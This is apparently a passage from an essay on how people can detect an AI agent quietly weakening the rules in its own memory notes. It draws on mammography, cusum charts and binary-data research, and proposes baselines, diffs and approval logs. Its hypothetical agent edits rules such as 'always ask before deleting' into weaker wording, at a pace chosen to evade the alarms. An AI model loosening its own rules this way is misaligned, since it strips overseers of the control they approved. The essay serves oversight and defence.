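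Radiologists screen for breast cancer by looking at mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. If they see something suspicious on a mammogram, they recall the woman for more tests, and most of these women don't have cancer. Comparing it with an earlier mammogram ought to help, because a tumor grows and a harmless lump often looks the same year after year.

*Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?* (Akwo, Trieu and Lewis, 2023) reviews 15 studies. In one of them, Sumkin and colleagues (2003) had 12 radiologists read 128 cases with and without earlier mammograms. Diagnostic Imaging's *How Does Access to Previous Mammography Exams Impact Current Mammography Interpretation* describes a newer experiment by Akwo's group. Eight readers judged 72 mammograms beside images from two to four years earlier, then again six months later without the earlier images.

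| Experiment | Earlier images | Cancers detected | False alarms | Sensitivity, z(H) − z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumkin's | No | 73% | 37% | 0.9 |
| Sumkin's | Yes | 71% | 28% | 1.1 |
| Akwo's | No | 71.3% | 23.7% | 1.3 |
| Akwo's | Yes | 67.5% | 8.9% | 1.8 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the averages. It suggests that earlier images helped the radiologists tell cancer from healthy tissue. The whole benefit was fewer false alarms. They detected slightly fewer cancers, but the drops were not statistically significant.

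Five of the seven other studies that measured the detection rate also found that earlier images had no effect on it. Akwo and colleagues suggest that radiologists may dismiss a lesion they can see if it looks the same in the earlier image. That is sensible for a harmless lump but dangerous for a slow-growing cancer, which can take two to five years to show even subtle changes. A reader of notes could make the same mistake by accepting a badly worded rule because it was also in last month's copy.

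The type of lesion may make a difference. Akwo, Trieu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, broke down the results for the 72 mammograms by lesion type. Radiologists detected 75% of star-shaped tumors with earlier images and 61% without them, but there were only five such tumors, and the statistical significance was borderline. Detection didn't improve for any of the other four types.

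Radiologists may also get more from an old image when they already have a reason to be suspicious. Burnside and colleagues compared routine screening with diagnostic mammograms, which doctors usually order because of a symptom or an earlier finding. In routine screening, radiologists found 5.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with earlier images and 5.5 without. In diagnostic work, they found 39 per 1,000 with earlier images and 11 without. The women with earlier images may have differed in other ways, so the images probably don't account for all of that gap. But the result fits the reading experiments, in which people noticed more changes to words that were relevant to a question they already had in mind.

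### How old the earlier scan should be

There is little evidence that comparing with an older scan makes slow change easier to see, though it should if the change is hard to see over one year. Some evidence suggests the opposite. Hayward, Ray and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Screening Mammography Outcomes Through Comparison With Multiple Prior Mammograms*, report that the radiologists in Sumkin's study raised significantly fewer false alarms with a one-year-old image than with a two-year-old one.

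Hayward and colleagues themselves studied the number of earlier images. They went through 46,288 screening mammograms from one center:

| Earlier images | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,789 | 16.6% | Not compared | Not compared |
| One | 5,758 | 7.8% | 4.3 | 5.6% |
| Two or more | 36,741 | 6.3% | 6.6 | 10.5% |

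They left the first row out of the cancer comparison because a woman's first screening picks up tumors that have built up over years.

The lower recall rate with several earlier images is fairly convincing. Women with only one earlier image were six years younger on average, and younger women are recalled more often, but the odds of a recall were still 14% lower with several images after the researchers adjusted for age. The most recent earlier image was also about a year newer for women with several, which could explain some of the difference.

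The extra cancers are less certain. Hayward and colleagues estimate that age would explain about 1 of the 2.3 extra cancers per 1,000. The group with one earlier image had only 25 cancers, so chance could easily explain the remaining 1.3.

Their explanation for why several images help is useful for notes. A breast looks different in each year's scan because of how the woman stands and how the technician takes the picture. With more images, a radiologist is more likely to find one taken in nearly the same way as the new one, which makes it easier to see that nothing has changed. A longer series also makes slow growth easier to see. The center's workstations therefore showed the two most recent earlier scans beside the new one.

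Differences in equipment can also spoil the comparison. The 2023 review includes an analysis of results from 612 radiologists, in which earlier images reduced recalls only if the same manufacturer's technology had produced both the old and new images.

Radiologists also don't always look at old images when they have to ask for them. In a Dutch study reported in HealthDay's *Access to prior mammograms reduces unnecessary referrals*, 12 experienced radiologists requested earlier mammograms in only 24% to 33% of cases. Someone who has to type a command to see an AI agent's notes from January may not bother either, so the program that opens the file should show the old version by default.

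If notes work like mammograms, a saved copy will mostly help readers drop mistaken suspicions. This matters because repeated false alarms make a reader less willing to object. With a copy, a reader can check seven suspicious rules in a few minutes, so staying suspicious takes little time.

Text is also easier to compare than scans, because an unchanged sentence is identical letter for letter, while no two mammograms of the same breast match exactly. A program can therefore list every changed word, and the reader only has to judge the changes.

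### Adding up small departures

Suppose a machine fills bags with an average of 500 grams of rice, with a standard deviation of 2 grams. An operator using a Shewhart chart plots the weight of each bag and investigates if one falls outside fixed limits. These are usually three standard deviations either side of the target, or 494 and 506 grams in this case.

Now the machine slips, and the average rises to 502 grams. Only about 2.3% of bags will weigh more than 506 grams, so the operator will wait 44 bags on average for an alarm. The alarm is slow because each point on the chart uses only one measurement, as SAS's *XCHART Statement* explains. The baseline doesn't cause the delay, since the target has stayed at 500 grams throughout. Twenty bags in a row at 502 grams would be very strong evidence of a shift, but none would set off the alarm.

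A cumulative sum chart, or cusum, adds the departures together:

S[t] = max(0, S[t−1] + x[t] − k)

Here x[t] is the number of grams by which bag t exceeds the target, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. A second sum does the same for bags that are too light. While the machine is on target, the allowance keeps bringing the sum back toward zero. After a lasting shift larger than k, the sum tends to climb. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends the method for small shifts and gradual drift.

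For a fair comparison, both charts should give false alarms equally often. With k at 1 gram and h at about 9.5 grams, the cusum gives a false alarm about every 370 bags, the same as the Shewhart chart. The Shewhart figures below come from the bell curve, and the cusum figures from a standard approximation.

| Lasting shift in the average | Average wait, Shewhart chart | Average wait, cusum |
|---|---|---|
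| None (false alarm) | 370 bags | 370 bags |
| 1 gram | 155 bags | 35 bags |
| 2 grams | 44 bags | 10 bags |

Both charts take only two or three bags to detect a large shift of 6 grams. The waits vary a lot around these averages. In simulations by SigmaXL, which makes statistics software, half of the cusum charts with no shift had given a false alarm by sample 255.

For an agent's notes, x[t] could be the number of rules weakened in month t. Suppose the agent weakens one rule a month, k is 0.6 and h is 2. The sum then grows by 0.4 a month. It equals h in month 5 and exceeds it in month 6, when it reaches 2.4 and triggers the alarm. That is two months after the reader who compared the 30-rule file with its starting version noticed the change.

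The same cusum would miss a slower drift, because the allowance k makes a low rate of weakening count as normal, however long it continues. If the agent weakens one rule every second month, the sum rises to 0.4 one month and falls back to zero the next. After two years, the agent has weakened 12 rules without setting off the alarm. A reader who compared the file with its starting version, with a tolerance of 10%, would have objected in month 7.

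Setting x[t] to the total number of rules now weaker than in the approved version removes this gap. The alarm then comes in month 3 whether the agent weakens a rule every month or every second month. But a single weakened rule that never changes again would also set off the alarm, in month 6, because the chart would count it at every reading. A reader who is happy with the new wording needs a way to take that rule out of the count.

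A cusum also needs accurate counts. Readers as accurate as the Glasgow students were with unfocused words would flag about 6.2 of the 30 rules in a month when nothing had changed, and about 6.7 in a month when one rule had. A chart of these flags would take years to show such a small difference. Charting only changes that someone has confirmed against a saved copy would be better.

Even a good chart is slow if it gets one reading a month, since ten readings take ten months. Agents can edit their notes many times a week, so updating the chart after every edit would make more sense.

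### Whether the lake froze

How a comparison presents a change can also affect whether people notice it. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested this with yes-or-no data. The idea came partly from Princeton, New Jersey, where residents missed skating on the local lake, which hadn't frozen over for several years.

*Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the work, describes an experiment with more than 700 people. Each person saw one graph of a fictional town's past winters. Some graphs showed the temperature, and others showed only whether the lake had frozen. The researchers generated the data so that the two kinds of graph had matching correlations.

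Compared with the other group, people who saw the lake graph thought climate change had affected the town more. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The researchers found the same pattern with real lake records. Their account gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

In another experiment, about 400 people said whether they saw a point where the pattern shifted, and chose the year of the biggest shift. People shown the lake graph were more likely to see such a point, and they agreed more about when it came. The researchers call this an "illusion" of sudden change, and suggest it may be why the lake graphs made more of an impression. They say emotional attachment could also play a part, or the lake graphs could be easier to read.

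These results show that yes-or-no data make a change look bigger, but not that they make people more accurate. Testing accuracy would also require towns whose winters had stayed the same, to see whether people shown lake graphs were more likely to report a change there too.

The illusion could mislead someone who tracks an agent's rules with yes-or-no questions. Here is how three such questions would treat a rule about deleting files as it weakens:

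| Current wording | Is there a rule about asking? | Must the agent ask every time? | Must it ever ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always ask" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Usually ask" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Ask when unsure" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You may ask" | Yes | No | No |

Anyone who relied on the first question would see no change. The second and third questions would each show only one sudden change, the second when "usually" appeared and the third at the end. The reader might then blame a change that took four versions on something else that happened that month, such as a software update. Keeping the dated wording beside the answers would prevent this mistake. The yes-or-no answer would still be useful for getting the reader's attention.

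### What to keep beside the notes

The experiments with mammograms are the best evidence that people judge better when they can see an earlier version. The closest evidence for using a list of rules is Kaliutau's checklist, which made model judges approve fewer altered passages, but nobody has tried it on people reading notes. The specific arrangements below are proposals.

The simplest method is to save an approved version of the notes and the self-description together, somewhere the agent can't edit. Whenever a person opens the file, a program can then show a diff between that version and the current one, so the reader sees how much has changed since approval. It could also show a diff against the previous version to make the latest changes easy to see. Hayward's radiologists similarly saw two earlier scans.

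The layout of the notes affects how useful a diff is. Many diff programs mark whole lines, so if all the rules are in one long paragraph, they mark the entire paragraph when a single word changes. Putting each rule on its own line and using a diff program that marks individual words solves this. The diff should also cover every file the agent loads, since rules can move between files.

A list of rules, by contrast, is used to check what the file requires, regardless of its wording. Someone writes concrete questions from the approved version, such as "May the agent delete a three-day-old draft without asking?" The reader answers from the current file before looking at the approved answer, because seeing that answer first might lead them to read it into an ambiguous rule.

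The list covers only what its author thought of. If the agent adds permission to send invoices, and no question mentions invoices, every answer could still be right. The reader should finish by looking for permissions that the list doesn't cover. Going through 30 questions every month would also be tedious, and a bored reader may start answering from memory. It might be better to ask about the few most dangerous actions each month and the rest less often.

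Some recommended checks would not detect a weakened rule. In *The Agent Memory Audit*, Daniel Vaughan (not the sociologist Diane Vaughan) describes a quarterly review for teams that use OpenAI's programming agent, Codex CLI. The team records the number of lines in the memory files, the length of the summary the agent loads, and the number of duplicates. These counts can show that a file is growing too fast, but they do not change when "always" becomes "usually".

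In another, more promising step of that review, the team gives the agent a task with a known good answer, once with its memory on and once with it off. The agent without memory is a baseline that doesn't change when the notes do, although it can change if the company updates the model. The comparison shows whether the notes help or harm the agent's work, but not whether they have changed. To find that out, the team could run the same task with the approved notes and with the current ones. A difference in behavior would matter even if nobody had noticed a difference in wording. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the team would need to repeat each task several times.

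### When the file is supposed to change

One objection to a fixed baseline is that notes are meant to change. An agent that learns ten useful facts a month adds 120 in a year. If it also weakens 12 rules in that time, a diff against January's version will show 132 changes, only one in eleven of them a weakened rule. The two-year-old mammograms may have had a similar problem, if harmless differences had built up along with the important ones.

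Some of this is easy to avoid. Facts and rules can go in separate files, with a fixed baseline only for the rules. Rules also change for good reasons, though, and for those a dated record of approved changes would help. An entry might look like this:

| Date | Old wording | New wording | Reason | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3 | "Always ask before deleting a file" | "Ask before deleting any file except temporary ones" | The agent can recreate temporary files | Ann |

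A program can apply the approved changes to the starting version and compare the result with the current file. Any remaining difference is a change nobody approved. If Ann approved nine of the 12 weakened rules, the ordinary diff would mark all 12, and this comparison would mark only the other three. The record also solves the problem with the cusum, because the reader can leave approved changes out of the count.

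But someone who approved all 12 changes would see no differences, so the record can't replace the comparison with the original. Every few months, the reader should look at the total change and ask whether they would accept it if it had arrived all at once. At NASA, each waiver became a precedent for the next, so an entry in the record shouldn't give an earlier approval as its only reason.

Wholesale rewording is harder to check, because a diff then marks nearly everything. The list of rules still works, since its questions don't depend on the wording, but using it takes more effort and judgment than reading a diff. It would be easier to prevent the problem by not letting the agent change style and content in the same edit. A reader could then reject any rewording that changes the answer to a question on the list, without having to decide whether the new answer is better. Keeping the wording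 of the most important rules fixed would also work, though it would leave some clumsy sentences.

Another risk is that the approved version changes too. If a team approves the current file every three months and makes it the new baseline, it is again comparing the file with a previous version, just at longer intervals.

The team could keep the first version and show it at every approval, even if it also uses newer baselines. It could also require a full review once the total change since the first version passes a set limit, even if each approved change was small. For that review, someone who has never worked with the agent could read the first and latest versions without being told which is which, and say which rules they would want the agent to follow. This reader won't have got used to the new wording, but also won't know why the team changed it, so they should see the recorded reasons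 after giving their first answer.

Sometimes the first version is out of date. If an agent that used to sort photographs now handles a company's invoices, its original rules are a poor standard for judging the new ones. Hayward and colleagues speculate that a very old mammogram may look so unlike the current one that comparing them is no better than having no earlier image. A team in this position needs a new baseline. It should choose one by reading the whole file as if somebody were proposing it for a new agent, not by approving a diff, and it should write down which of the old protections it has decided to give up.
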